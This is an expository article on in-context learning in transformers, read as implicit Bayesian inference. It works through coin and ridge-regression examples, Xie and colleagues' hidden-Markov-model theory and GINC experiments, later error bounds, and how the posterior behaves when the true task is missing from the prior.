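# In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference, and what happens on tasks outside the pretraining distribution

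## In-context learning, priors over tasks, and what counts as a new task

In in-context learning, a trained model adapts to a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Researchers study it mostly in transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, which take in a sequence of symbols and output a probability for each possible next one. One account treats in-context learning as approximate Bayesian inference, in which training on many tasks gives the network the equivalent of a prior over tasks, and the examples in a prompt shift probability towards the tasks that fit them. This account makes exact predictions in simple settings, so researchers can check where trained transformers follow it, with tasks absent from the training data as the hardest test.

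*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example prompt with three lines: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gives the highest probability to "Polish", though no line states that the task is to name nationalities. On its own, the third line could just as well continue with "born" or "a physicist". Only the two finished lines make a nationality the natural continuation.

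Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes in-context learning as a fixed network inferring a hidden rule from a finite set of examples in the prompt and applying it to a new query. Only the network's internal activations differ from one prompt to the next. A model that responds to its prompt is not necessarily learning in context, because any model that conditions on its input will change its output when the input changes.

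### Drawing a task, then drawing examples

The Bayesian account assumes a two-level model. The upper level is the pretraining task distribution, where a task is the hidden rule or distribution that generates one prompt's examples, such as the bias of a coin or the coefficients of a linear function. For each training sequence, the experimenter draws one task from this distribution and then, at the lower level, draws all the sequence's examples from that task. This structure is older than neural networks, and Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, trace it through statistical models of grouped data, such as pupils within schools, where each group has its own parameters and a shared prior links the groups.

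The upper level can involve more than one draw. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, first draw a family of functions (such as linear functions or weighted sums of fixed curves), then a function from that family, then noisy examples of that function. The first two draws together are equivalent to one draw from a mixture prior.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a loop of four steps: clear the network's memory, draw a task, generate a sequence from it, and adjust the weights to predict that sequence a little better. The network receives only the sequence, not the task. For language models, nobody writes down the distribution over tasks. Genewein and colleagues regard these models as implicitly trained on an unknown and very rich distribution of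 data generators, which makes the Bayesian interpretation much harder to check than in a laboratory setting.

Three distributions do the work. The prior p(t) is the probability of task t before any example has appeared. The posterior p(t | c) is its probability once the context c, the part of the sequence seen so far, is known. Bayes' rule gives it:

p(t | c) = P(c | t) p(t) / Σₜ′ P(c | t′) p(t′)

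The posterior predictive distribution is the prediction obtained by averaging over tasks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

P(next | c) = Σₜ P(next | c, t) p(t | c)

When tasks vary continuously, the sums become integrals, which rarely have a closed form. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) trained transformers to output the posterior predictive distribution without first computing the posterior, using synthetic datasets drawn from an explicit prior. They called these models prior-data fitted networks.

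### Why log loss leads to the posterior predictive distribution

The usual training objective is log loss. On one symbol it equals −log q, where q is the probability that the predictor had given to the symbol that actually came next, and the loss on a sequence is the sum over its symbols. Let P(s) be the probability of a whole sequence s under the two-level process, and let Q(s) be the product of the network's successive next-symbol probabilities. Then

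E[−log Q(s)] − E[−log P(s)] = Σₛ P(s) log [P(s) / Q(s)] = KL(P‖Q)

with expectations over sequences from P. The last quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over sequences drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It can't be negative. Since log z is at most z − 1, the sum Σₛ P(s) log [Q(s)/P(s)] is at most Σₛ Q(s) − Σₛ P(s), which is at most zero, and equality requires Q = P. So the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is P itself, and by the product rule P's probability for the next symbol after a context c is the posterior predictive distribution.

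The same divergence splits into one term per position in the sequence. Each term is the KL divergence between the exact and learned predictions after a context c, averaged over contexts weighted by how often they occur in training. Müller and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a dataset followed by a query. Their training loss equals the expected KL divergence between the posterior predictive distribution and the model's prediction, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the weights.

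This derivation describes the minimum of an expected loss, which a real network may not reach. It does not depend on the transformer architecture or on how a network computes its output. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for Bayes-optimal behaviour: some setting of the weights must represent the Bayesian solution, and training must converge to it. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) derives that a sufficiently flexible model that minimizes log loss on a fixed, finite collection of sequences reproduces the empirical distribution of that collection. The argument for the posterior predictive therefore holds only if training supplies fresh sequences or the model does not simply memorize the old ones.

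If both conditions hold, the network has amortized the inference, in the terminology of *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The computation needed to work out the Bayesian answer happens during training, and each later prompt needs only an ordinary pass through the network. The remaining gap between the network's predictions and the exact posterior predictive distribution is the amortization error.

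### Two coins

Take two coins, one with heads probability 0.2 and the other with 0.8, each equally likely beforehand. The experimenter picks one, hides which, and flips heads, heads, tails. The 0.8 coin gives this sequence probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the 0.2 coin gives it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The posterior on the 0.8 coin is therefore 0.128 / 0.160 = 0.8, and the posterior predictive probability of heads on the next flip is

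0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. The prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.68 after the first head, to about 0.76 after the second, and back to 0.68 after the tail. The order of the flips doesn't affect the final prediction. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states the general condition, exchangeability, under which the order of a task's examples carries no information, so the posterior and the posterior predictive depend only on which examples appeared and how often.

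The prediction of 0.68 matches neither coin. A predictor that chose the more probable coin and answered 0.8 would have an expected excess loss on the next flip of KL(0.68‖0.8), about 0.040 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss under natural logarithms). Hedging is better here because there is still little evidence about which coin is being flipped.

A predictor that knew the coin would do better than either. Before the first flip, the Bayesian answer of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69 nats, against 0.50 for a predictor told which coin is in play. No learner can avoid this difference of 0.19, because it comes from not knowing the task rather than from faulty inference. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) defines a learner's loss relative to a predictor that knows the task, as the extra information needed to encode a new example beyond what the true distribution would require. "Bayes-optimal"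 instead means that no predictor that has to infer the task from the examples has a lower average loss under the stated prior.

A different prior gives a different optimal prediction from the same flips. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the Bayesian prediction is Laplace's rule, (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), and heads, heads, tails gives 0.6. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins drawn from this uniform prior, then looked for a prefix that would make them predict like the two-coin predictor. They tried runs of ordinary flips and also soft prefixes, which are sequences of arbitrary vectors that correspond to no real symbol. No prefix of length six worked, and neither did soft prefixes of length 25, but further training of all the weights did. The theory explains why ordinary flips failed. Under a uniform prior the posterior always has a single peak, so no run of heads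 and tails can leave it divided between 0.2 and 0.8. The theory does not strictly cover soft prefixes, though they failed too. A prompt can move a network towards one of the tasks in its prior, but in these experiments it could not give the network a new prior.

### Ridge regression as a Bayesian predictor

Most of the experiments on in-context learning with a known prior use linear regression. A task is a vector w of D coefficients, each example pairs an input x with a target y = w·x + noise, and the prompt ends with an input whose target is missing. Ordinary least squares picks the w that minimizes the sum of squared errors on the examples. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients and picks the w that minimizes

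Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The solution is ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the inputs, y is the list of targets and I is the identity matrix.

The penalty looks like a practical device for keeping estimates stable, yet it follows from a prior. Suppose that each coefficient comes independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ², and that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The logarithm of the posterior density of w is then, up to a constant,

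−(1/2σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² − (1/2τ²) ‖w‖²

Multiplying by −2σ² turns this into the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ², the value Zhao gives. Because the expression is quadratic in w, the posterior is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean. Ridge regression with that λ therefore returns the posterior mean of w, and ŵ·x is the posterior mean of the next target, apart from noise. Shrinkage towards zero increases with noisier data and decreases with a wider prior.

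In one dimension, with τ² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, a single example with x = 1 and y = 1 gives ŵ = 1/1.25 = 0.8, where least squares would give 1.

Regression experiments usually train on squared error in place of log loss, and the posterior mean is the right target for that loss, since the mean of a distribution is the number with the smallest expected squared distance from a draw. Wakayama and Suzuki split the expected squared error of any in-context predictor into a Bayes Gap, the average squared distance between the predictor and the posterior mean, and a Posterior Variance, the uncertainty about the task that remains after the examples. Better training can reduce only the Bayes Gap. (Under log loss the optimum is a whole distribution: a Gaussian centred on ŵ·x, with a variance that adds uncertainty about w to the noise.)

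### Four kinds of novelty

Whether a task counts as new depends on which prior is meant. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) make the choice explicit in a regression experiment in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew M coefficient vectors from an eight-dimensional standard Gaussian and fixed the list. Every training sequence used one vector from the list, with fresh inputs and noise. The Gaussian is the task-generating distribution, the wider distribution from which the experimenter samples a finite set of training tasks, while the pretraining task distribution includes only the vectors on the list.

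Each distribution has its own Bayes-optimal predictor. The memorizing predictor's prior is the finite list of vectors. It weights each vector by exp(−S/2σ²), where S is that vector's sum of squared errors on the prompt's examples. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and predicts with the weighted average of the vectors. The generalizing predictor's prior is the whole Gaussian, so it is ridge regression, with λ = 0.25 at this experiment's noise level.

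The mildest form of novelty is a task from pretraining with new data. The coefficient vector was used in pretraining, but the inputs and noise are new, so the network cannot succeed by recalling a stored sequence. Raventós and colleagues treat the error in this case as ordinary test error, and the memorizing predictor minimizes it by construction.

An unseen task is absent from the list but comes from the same Gaussian. Its vector differs from all M training vectors with probability one, so it lies outside the support of the memorizing predictor's prior, the set of tasks to which that prior gives probability. For the generalizing predictor, it is an ordinary draw from the prior. Raventós and colleagues call such tasks "fundamentally new", which is accurate relative to the list but overstates their novelty relative to the Gaussian that generated it. Genewein and colleagues would not count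 a coin bias as a substantially novel task just because it happened never to occur in training on uniformly random coins.

An out-of-distribution task lies outside the support of the task-generating distribution. Genewein and colleagues' "novel atomic" tasks are examples, because the prior gives them no probability and they demand behaviour unlike that of any predictor in the training mixture. In the coin example, a source in which each flip depends on the previous one would qualify. A Gaussian prior gives positive density to every coefficient vector, so a vector ten times longer than any in training is extremely improbable but still inside the support, whereas a quadratic function is outside it. Zhao points out that training on a mixture of two task families gives no guarantee for tasks that lie between them if training rarely or never samples that region.

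The prompt can also change while the task stays familiar. For example, the inputs x may come from a different region than in training. If inputs do not depend on the task, their distribution cancels in Bayes' rule, so this shift leaves the exact Bayesian predictor unchanged. But a trained network has learned to approximate that predictor only where the training inputs fell. For a simplified transformer, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the shift adds to the Bayes Gap a term proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the old and new input distributions (roughly, how far probability has to move to turn one into the other), while the Posterior Variance depends only on the new setting.

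A change of prompt format can be more harmful, because it can affect the likelihood. In Xie and colleagues' example, biographies in the training text go from name to nationality to occupation, but the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", a transition that rarely appears in such text. These improbable transitions between examples can distort the inference about the task. Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the examples outweigh this distortion.

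### A missing task and an impossible prompt

A task can be missing from the prior even though every prompt it generates is possible under the prior. In the regression experiment the noise is Gaussian, which gives positive density to errors of any size, so every listed vector assigns some density to any finite set of targets. If a listed vector misses fifteen targets by 1 each, its weight before rescaling is e⁻³⁰, about 10⁻¹³. If the true vector is absent and all the listed ones miss by similar amounts, all the weights are tiny, but rescaling still makes them sum to one, and the memorizing predictor returns a definite answer. Similarly, the 0.2 and 0.8 coins both give positive probability to every finite run of flips, even one produced by a third coin.

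Without noise, a single example from a vector missing from the list will almost surely contradict every vector on it. All the likelihoods are then zero, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. With a Gaussian prior and no noise, the same failure takes more examples. Eight examples in eight dimensions always fit some linear function, but after a ninth from a nonlinear rule, generally no linear function fits all nine. Müller and colleagues therefore claim a match between the ideal network and the posterior predictive distribution only where that distribution is defined, and Xie and colleagues adopt assumptions that keep their prompts from having zero probability. The network's output on a prompt with zero probability does not affect the expected training loss.

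Prompts that are possible but extremely rare come close to that condition in practice. The excess loss weights each error by the probability of its context, so an error of 5 nats on contexts with total probability 10⁻⁹ adds only 5 × 10⁻⁹ nats to the expected loss. The Bayesian formula still gives one exact answer for such a prompt, but the training loss barely penalizes the network for giving a different one.

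## Theory when the test task is in the prior

Xie and colleagues proved that Bayesian inference can find the right task if it is in the prior, even when the prompt's jumps between examples rarely occur in training documents. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning.

### Documents, concepts and prompts

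In this theory, documents come from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves through a sequence of hidden states and emits one visible token from each. The probabilities of moving from one state to another depend on a parameter θ, which Xie and colleagues call the latent concept and which has the role of the task. The generator draws θ from a prior p(θ) once per document and keeps it fixed throughout. In the biographies, the concept is the usual order from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such documents well, a network has to infer the concept from the earlier sentences.

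A prompt has n examples, all generated under one concept θ*. Each example starts from a hidden state drawn from a separate distribution, and the model then generates k tokens under θ*. The first k − 1 tokens are the input and the last is the output. A delimiter, such as a line break, separates the examples, and the prompt ends with a test input x whose output y is missing. Because the hidden state is drawn anew for each example, the prompt as a whole is improbable even under θ*.

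The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is the standard result on how a posterior concentrates as data accumulate. It does not cover this case because it typically assumes independent observations or observations drawn from the model itself.

### How the posterior selects a concept

Let S stand for the n examples, and let the family of concepts be finite. In the posterior predictive distribution, each concept θ has a weight proportional to p(S, x | θ) p(θ). Dividing every weight by the same constant, p(S, x | θ*), gives

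p(y | S, x) ∝ Σ_θ p(y | S, x, θ) · exp(n·rₙ(θ)) · p(θ)

rₙ(θ) = (1/n) log [p(S, x | θ) / p(S, x | θ*)]

The quantity rₙ(θ) is a log-likelihood ratio averaged over examples. For the true concept the ratio is 1, so rₙ is 0 and the factor exp(n·rₙ) equals 1 however long the prompt is. For any other concept, the factor shrinks exponentially with n if rₙ converges to a negative number. At rₙ = −0.5, the factor is about 0.007 after ten examples and 0.00005 after twenty.

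Because only ratios matter, the improbability of the prompt does no harm by itself. A prompt with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ under θ* still identifies θ* if its probability under every rival is 10⁻⁵⁰. The danger is that the unnatural parts of the prompt happen to favour a rival. Xie and colleagues bound how far they can do so and arrive at a distinguishability condition. For every concept θ other than θ*,

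Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim, with j running from 1 to k

Here KLⱼ is the average KL divergence between the true distribution of an example's j-th token, given the tokens before it, and the distribution under θ. The left side is the evidence that one example provides against θ. On the right, ε_start is log(1/c₈), where c₈ is the lowest probability of any hidden state starting a document under θ*. This term accounts for examples that start in hidden states where documents rarely start.

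The delimiter term is 2 log(c₂/c₁) + log(c₄/c₃). The probability of moving to a delimiter state is above c₁ under θ* and below c₂ under the other concepts, and the probability of starting a document in such a state is between c₃ and c₄. The term is small when the delimiter is about equally common everywhere, under every concept.

If the condition holds, rₙ has a negative limit for every rival, and only the term for θ* remains. The most probable output under the pretraining distribution then converges to the most probable output under the true task. This step also requires the examples' starting states to resemble those that follow a delimiter in documents. The smaller the margin between the best and second-best outputs, the closer the resemblance must be.

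The guarantee covers only which answer is most probable, not the probabilities themselves, and it holds only as the number of examples goes to infinity. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, object that it therefore does not explain learning from very short prompts, and call its assumptions contrived.

The evidence on the left side grows with the length of an example, while the error terms stay fixed. Longer examples should therefore help, and the input tokens count as evidence along with the output. But the error terms can be large. The synthetic dataset that Xie and colleagues built has 100 hidden states, so c₈ is at most 0.01 and ε_start is at least log 100, or 4.6 nats. Ignoring the delimiter term, a ten-token example would have to supply 0.46 nats per token against every rival, and a three-token example about 1.5. The condition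 is sufficient but not necessary, because it comes from an upper bound on rₙ.

It always fails when concepts vary continuously, since some other concepts lie arbitrarily close to θ*, but these concepts also make nearly the same predictions as θ*. For this case Xie and colleagues prove, under a smoothness condition, that the excess error left after infinitely many examples falls roughly as 1/k. They prove a similar bound for test inputs of random length, without the smoothness condition.

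### Two assumptions behind the theorem

Assumption 4 of the theorem, well-specification, requires the prompt's concept θ* to be in the family Θ from which the training documents came. The argument depends on this because only the term for θ* keeps its weight. If θ* is missing from the sum, every factor exp(n·rₙ) may shrink, and after rescaling the prediction comes from whichever concepts lose weight most slowly. Xie and colleagues leave that case to future work.

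The theorem also assumes that the language model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. The result is therefore about the conditional probabilities of a mixture of hidden Markov models, so it would hold for any architecture that reproduced them. Assuming an exact fit is much stronger than assuming a low training loss, because the loss barely penalizes errors on sequences as improbable as these prompts.

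### The GINC experiments

To test whether networks that only approximately fit the pretraining distribution behave the same way, Xie and colleagues generated the Generative IN-Context learning dataset (GINC). Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a fixed table gives the token for each pair, much as "Einstein" and "nationality" give "German". The entity rarely changes between steps, while the property changes quickly. A concept is a transition table for the properties. The training data had 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in total, drawn from five equally likely concepts.

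They trained transformers modelled on OpenAI's GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates an internal memory. The test prompts had up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each, and the correct answer was always the most probable output. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, in line with the theory. The results with 64 examples of ten tokens were as follows:

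| Network | Parameters | Validation loss, 50-token vocabulary | Accuracy, 50 tokens | Accuracy, 100 tokens | Accuracy, 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29M | 1.50 | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85M | 1.33 | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115M | 1.33 | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28M | 1.35 | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

A larger vocabulary makes the problem easier because each token reveals more about the hidden state. Xie and colleagues emphasize that the 16-layer transformer was more accurate than the 12-layer one at the same validation loss, but this evidence is weak because the 95% intervals overlap at the two smaller vocabularies and the advantage disappears at the largest.

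The LSTM is better evidence. With the smallest vocabulary, it had a slightly higher loss than the two larger transformers but was more than ten points more accurate on prompts. Networks that fitted the pretraining distribution exactly would all give the same answers. These networks fitted it about equally well on ordinary documents but differed on prompts, so the perfect-fit assumption leaves out something that matters a lot for accuracy on prompts.

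Further tests used the four-layer transformer and the 50-token vocabulary. When the transformer was trained on a single concept, its accuracy stayed flat as the number of examples grew. This fits the Bayesian account, because a predictor with one concept in its prior has no task left to identify. Training on random transitions, which exposed the network to every possible pair of successive tokens, did not produce in-context learning either, so variety in the tokens was evidently not enough without a shared concept to infer.

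In the remaining test, the prompts came from five random concepts absent from pretraining, and in-context learning failed. The theorem doesn't apply to these prompts because they violate Assumption 4. Failure is unsurprising for a predictor whose prior contains only five tasks. The result also comes from one small network that reached only 60% on its training concepts, so it doesn't establish whether transformers in general are limited to their training tasks.

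The order of examples also affected accuracy. Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points within a set. In the coin and regression settings, sensitivity to order would reveal a departure from exact Bayesian prediction. It does not necessarily do so here, because joined examples are not independent under the pretraining distribution, and the exact posterior predictive may itself depend on their order. The experiments scored networks against the correct answer rather than against that exact prediction, so the results do not show whether the sensitivity is consistent with exact Bayesian prediction or a departure from it.

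In a variant with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, though it could recover with more. Xie and colleagues suggest that the prompt's unnatural structure interferes with prediction until the examples provide enough evidence about the concept.

They also tested the prediction that longer examples help on GPT-3, using LAMBADA, a passage-completion test. Five short examples gave 69.8% accuracy and five examples about twice as long gave 70.7%, even though the test passages were short. Repeating the five short examples did not help (69.6%), while ten different short ones gave 71.4%. The differences agree with the theory but are small, and the examples came from a pool of only 47.

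### The cost of not knowing the task

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, criticize the perfect-fit assumption for hiding how pretraining affects in-context learning, and they regard hidden Markov models as too restrictive. Their own model allows a hidden concept z to govern the relation between inputs and responses in more general ways. They first keep the perfect fit and derive a bound that, unlike the theorem of Xie and colleagues, applies to prompts of any length. The proof takes one line. The predictor's probability for a series of responses r₁, …, rₜ is an average over concepts, so it is at least as large as the true concept's share:

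P(r₁, …, rₜ) = Σ_z p(z) P(r₁, …, rₜ | z) ≥ p(z*) P(r₁, …, rₜ | z*)

Taking logarithms shows that the total extra log loss, compared with a predictor that knows z*, is at most log(1/p(z*)). The average over t examples is therefore at most log(1/p(z*))/t. For the two coins, not knowing which one is in play adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the total loss over a sequence of any length. For five equally likely tasks, the limit is 1.61 nats, or 0.1 nats per example over sixteen examples. The model is simple because it assumes that pretraining sequences are already series of examples, so it leaves out the awkward joins that Xie and colleagues had to handle.

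Zhang and colleagues then drop the assumption of a perfect fit, which adds the pretrained model's error to the 1/t bound. One part of this error reflects what the architecture can represent and falls exponentially with the transformer's depth. The other part falls with the number of pretraining tokens. Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions, and they also construct a variant of it that carries out the Bayesian averaging. The variant coincides with the usual softmax attention in the limit of an infinitely long prompt. The construction proves that suitable weights exist for the variant, but not that training finds them.

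Jeon and colleagues express the cost of not knowing the task as an amount of information. For a sequence H of length T generated under an unknown θ, the lowest achievable average log loss is exactly

H(H | θ)/T + I(H; θ)/T

The first term is the randomness that remains when θ is known. The second contains the mutual information between the sequence and θ, which is how much the sequence reveals about θ. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of θ, so for five equally likely tasks it is again at most log 5, or 1.61 nats.

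The same approach covers learning the prior itself. In a corpus of many documents, each document has its own θ, and all of them depend on shared parameters that the learner does not know. The loss of an ideal learner then splits into irreducible error, the error from having to learn what the documents share, and the error from having to learn each document's own θ. The total falls as the number and length of the documents increase, and the proof needs no assumption about how quickly the influence of a sequence's beginning fades. But the main analysis assumes an exact Bayesian learner that updates on every document, whereas a real network adjusts its weights by gradient descent.

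### How far a trained transformer is from the Bayesian predictor

Wakayama and Suzuki study a network fitted to a finite number of prompts, and they bound its Bayes Gap and the Posterior Variance separately.

The bound on the Bayes Gap applies to a simplified transformer with uniform attention. A first network turns every example into m features, the model averages these features with equal weights, and a second network combines the average with the query to produce a prediction. Equal weights lose nothing essential here, since examples drawn independently from one task have no meaningful order. After training on N prompts of L examples each, the expected Bayes Gap is at most, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

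m^(−2α/d) + m/(LN) + 1/N

where d is the number of input dimensions plus one and α, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction changes with the examples. More features reduce the first term, because the network can then represent the Bayesian predictor more finely, but they increase the second, because there is more to estimate. The best compromise gives (LN)^(−2α/(d+2α)) + 1/N. For inputs with five dimensions and α = 1, the first part falls as the fourth root of LN, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

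The 1/N term does not depend on prompt length. Each training prompt uses a newly drawn task, so N is also the number of training tasks, and in this bound longer prompts cannot make up for too few tasks. The target throughout is the generalizing predictor. The theorem does not cover designs like that of Raventós and colleagues, in which many training prompts share each task.

For the Posterior Variance, Wakayama and Suzuki consider a prior that mixes T families of functions. If the true family has prior probability a, the expected variance after k examples is at most the minimax risk of that family plus

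5B² [ ((1 − a)/a) e^(−Dk/2) + (T − 1) e^(−Ck) ]

The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case error that any predictor can guarantee when it knows the family. The added expression is the extra error from having to identify the family. B bounds the size of the functions, D measures how strongly each example distinguishes the true family from the closest alternative, and C is another positive constant. This extra error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and the prompt length needed to identify the family grows only with the logarithm of the number of families. Once the family is identified, the remaining error comes from learning one function within it. This part of the theory does not depend on the architecture.

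Wakayama and Suzuki tested both results on a standard 12-layer GPT-2 architecture, though they have not proved their bound on the Bayes Gap for it. The tasks were an equal mixture of linear functions and functions of tanh-transformed inputs, so they could compute the exact Bayesian prediction. The gap generally shrank as N or L increased. A formula combining N and L explained 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, compared with 3% for N alone and 2% for L alone. This comparison somewhat favors the combined formula, because it has an extra parameter and both N and L varied in the pooled data. Wakayama and Suzuki claim support for the general form of the bound, not for its constants or exponents.

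After training on 12.8 million prompts, the network's Bayes Gap was below 0.01. Within three or four examples, its error was close to that of a Bayesian predictor told which family was in use. The results were less clear on a harder mixture of three families. At the lowest noise level, the squared error after one example was 19.2 for the transformer, 18.0 for the exact Bayesian predictor and 4.1 for the predictor told the family. After five examples, the figures were 0.156, 0.109 and 0.013. The transformer's error was then close to the informed predictor's in absolute terms, but still about twelve times as large. The exact Bayesian predictor had most of the same excess error, so the excess came more from uncertainty about the family than from poor training.

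The bound assumes a perfect fit to the training sample instead of to the pretraining distribution. It applies to the network with the lowest training loss in its class, which gradient descent may not find. Wakayama and Suzuki say the bound is difficult to extend to softmax attention because the attention weights would then depend on the prompt.

Better optimization theory would not extend these guarantees to tasks outside the prior. Zhang and colleagues' bound contains log(1/p(z*)), and Wakayama and Suzuki's identification term contains (1 − a)/a, the prior odds against the true family. Both quantities grow without limit as the prior probability of the true task or family approaches zero.

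## Theory when the test task is missing from the prior

Bayes' rule multiplies each task's prior probability by a likelihood, so a task with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, whatever the prompt contains. If the true task is missing from the prior, the posterior can only shift among wrong tasks. Statisticians call this misspecification, and they had worked out which wrong tasks the posterior favours long before transformers existed.

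### Convergence to the closest task

Suppose examples are drawn independently from a true distribution p*, and the prior covers a finite set of tasks, each with a distribution p_θ that differs from p*. As examples accumulate, the average log-likelihood under θ approaches Σₓ p*(x) log p_θ(x), which is a constant minus KL(p*‖p_θ). If one task's divergence from p* exceeds another's by Δ, its posterior weight relative to the other shrinks roughly as e^(−nΔ) after n examples. The prior weights contribute only a constant factor to this ratio, so the posterior concentrates on whichever task in the prior's support has the smallest KL divergence from p*.

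Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up within a set he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true parameter value if the model is correct, but may contain several values if it is not. Berk gave an example with several values in which the posterior never converges to any distribution over them. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, without assuming the model is correct.

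Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the theory to models too large to describe with a finite number of parameters. They assume that the model contains a distribution closest to the truth and that its KL divergence from the truth is finite. The posterior then concentrates around that distribution at a rate that depends on how much prior mass lies near it and how large the model is, measured by the number of convex sets needed to cover the distributions at a given distance from it.

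In regression with a finite list of vectors, standard Gaussian inputs and noise variance σ², the KL divergence per example between a missing vector w* and a listed vector w is ‖w − w*‖²/(2σ²), so the memorizing predictor converges to the listed vector nearest w*. At the noise level of Raventós and colleagues (σ² = 0.25), a listed vector at distance 1 from w* has a divergence of 2 nats and one at distance 1.5 has 4.5 nats. Each example therefore typically cuts the second vector's weight relative to the first by a factor of about twelve. Almost all the posterior weight moves to the first vector, and the predictor's expected squared error stays 1 above the noise variance however long the prompt is.

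### Two coins with the true coin missing

Take the predictor whose prior contains only the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, and let the true coin land heads with probability 0.6. Each toss still changes the odds by a factor of four, so the log odds in favour of the 0.8 coin increase by 0.28 nats per toss on average. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are 4²⁰, about a trillion to one, and the prediction is 0.8 to many decimal places. The expected excess loss is then

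KL(0.6‖0.8) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105 nats per toss

and it never falls. Evidence has even made the predictor worse. Before the first toss it predicted 0.5, with an expected excess loss of only 0.020 nats.

A fair coin is equally far from both coins in the prior. The log odds now follow a random walk with no drift, moving up or down by log 4 (1.39 nats) with each toss. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about ten, which gives odds of about a million to one in favor of one coin. But the walk keeps returning to zero, so the prediction keeps swinging between values near 0.2 and 0.8. Near either value, the expected excess loss is 0.223 nats per toss, even though weighting the two coins equally would predict the fair coin exactly.

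A predictor with a uniform prior over all biases converges to the true bias in both cases, 0.6 for the first coin and 0.5 for the fair one. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, for example, Laplace's rule gives a predicted probability of heads of 61/102, or 0.598. But this predictor does worse than the two-coin predictor on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, where its excess loss falls roughly as 1/(2n) while the two-coin predictor's falls exponentially.

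A different updating rule can repair part of the damage without adding any coins to the prior. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study a learner that moves only part of the way towards each Bayesian update:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update

The step γ shrinks as observations accumulate, for example as 1/n. If there are finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, the observations are independent, and every hypothesis gives every outcome positive probability, the learner's predictions provably converge to the mixture of hypotheses closest to the truth. With the 0.6 coin, the belief approaches 2/3 on the 0.8 coin and 1/3 on the 0.2 coin, which gives a prediction of exactly 0.6. Bayesian updating instead selects the closest single hypothesis. The slow rule has no such advantage for a 0.9 coin, because no mixture of the two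 coins exceeds 0.8.

Training on the two coins would not favour this rule, since the exact posterior predictive has the lowest expected training loss. But the rule's success on the 0.6 coin shows that a network that departs from exact Bayesian prediction could do better on a missing task.

### What training leaves open

All this describes an exact Bayesian predictor, but a trained network only has to match that predictor on prompts that contribute noticeably to the training loss. Short runs from the 0.6 coin do contribute, because about 4.7% of ten-toss training sequences from the two-coin prior have six heads, and a network that predicted poorly on them would have a higher training loss.

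At 100 tosses, however, a typical sequence from the 0.6 coin has 60 heads and is only about e^(−10.5) times as probable under the 0.8 coin as under the 0.6 coin, or roughly 1/35,000. The two-coin training distribution produces exactly 60 heads in about 1.2 of every million 100-toss sequences, whereas the 0.6 coin does so in 8% of them. If a network's loss were one nat higher on every such prompt, its expected training loss at that position would rise by about a millionth of a nat. Training loss would therefore barely change whether the network predicted 0.8, like the exact Bayesian, or 0.6, like a rule that tracks the proportion of heads.

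This argument doesn't imply that the network will depart from the Bayesian predictor. The network may well apply the rule it learned on common prompts to rare ones. Whether it does depends on the architecture and the optimizer, which Berk's theorem doesn't cover.

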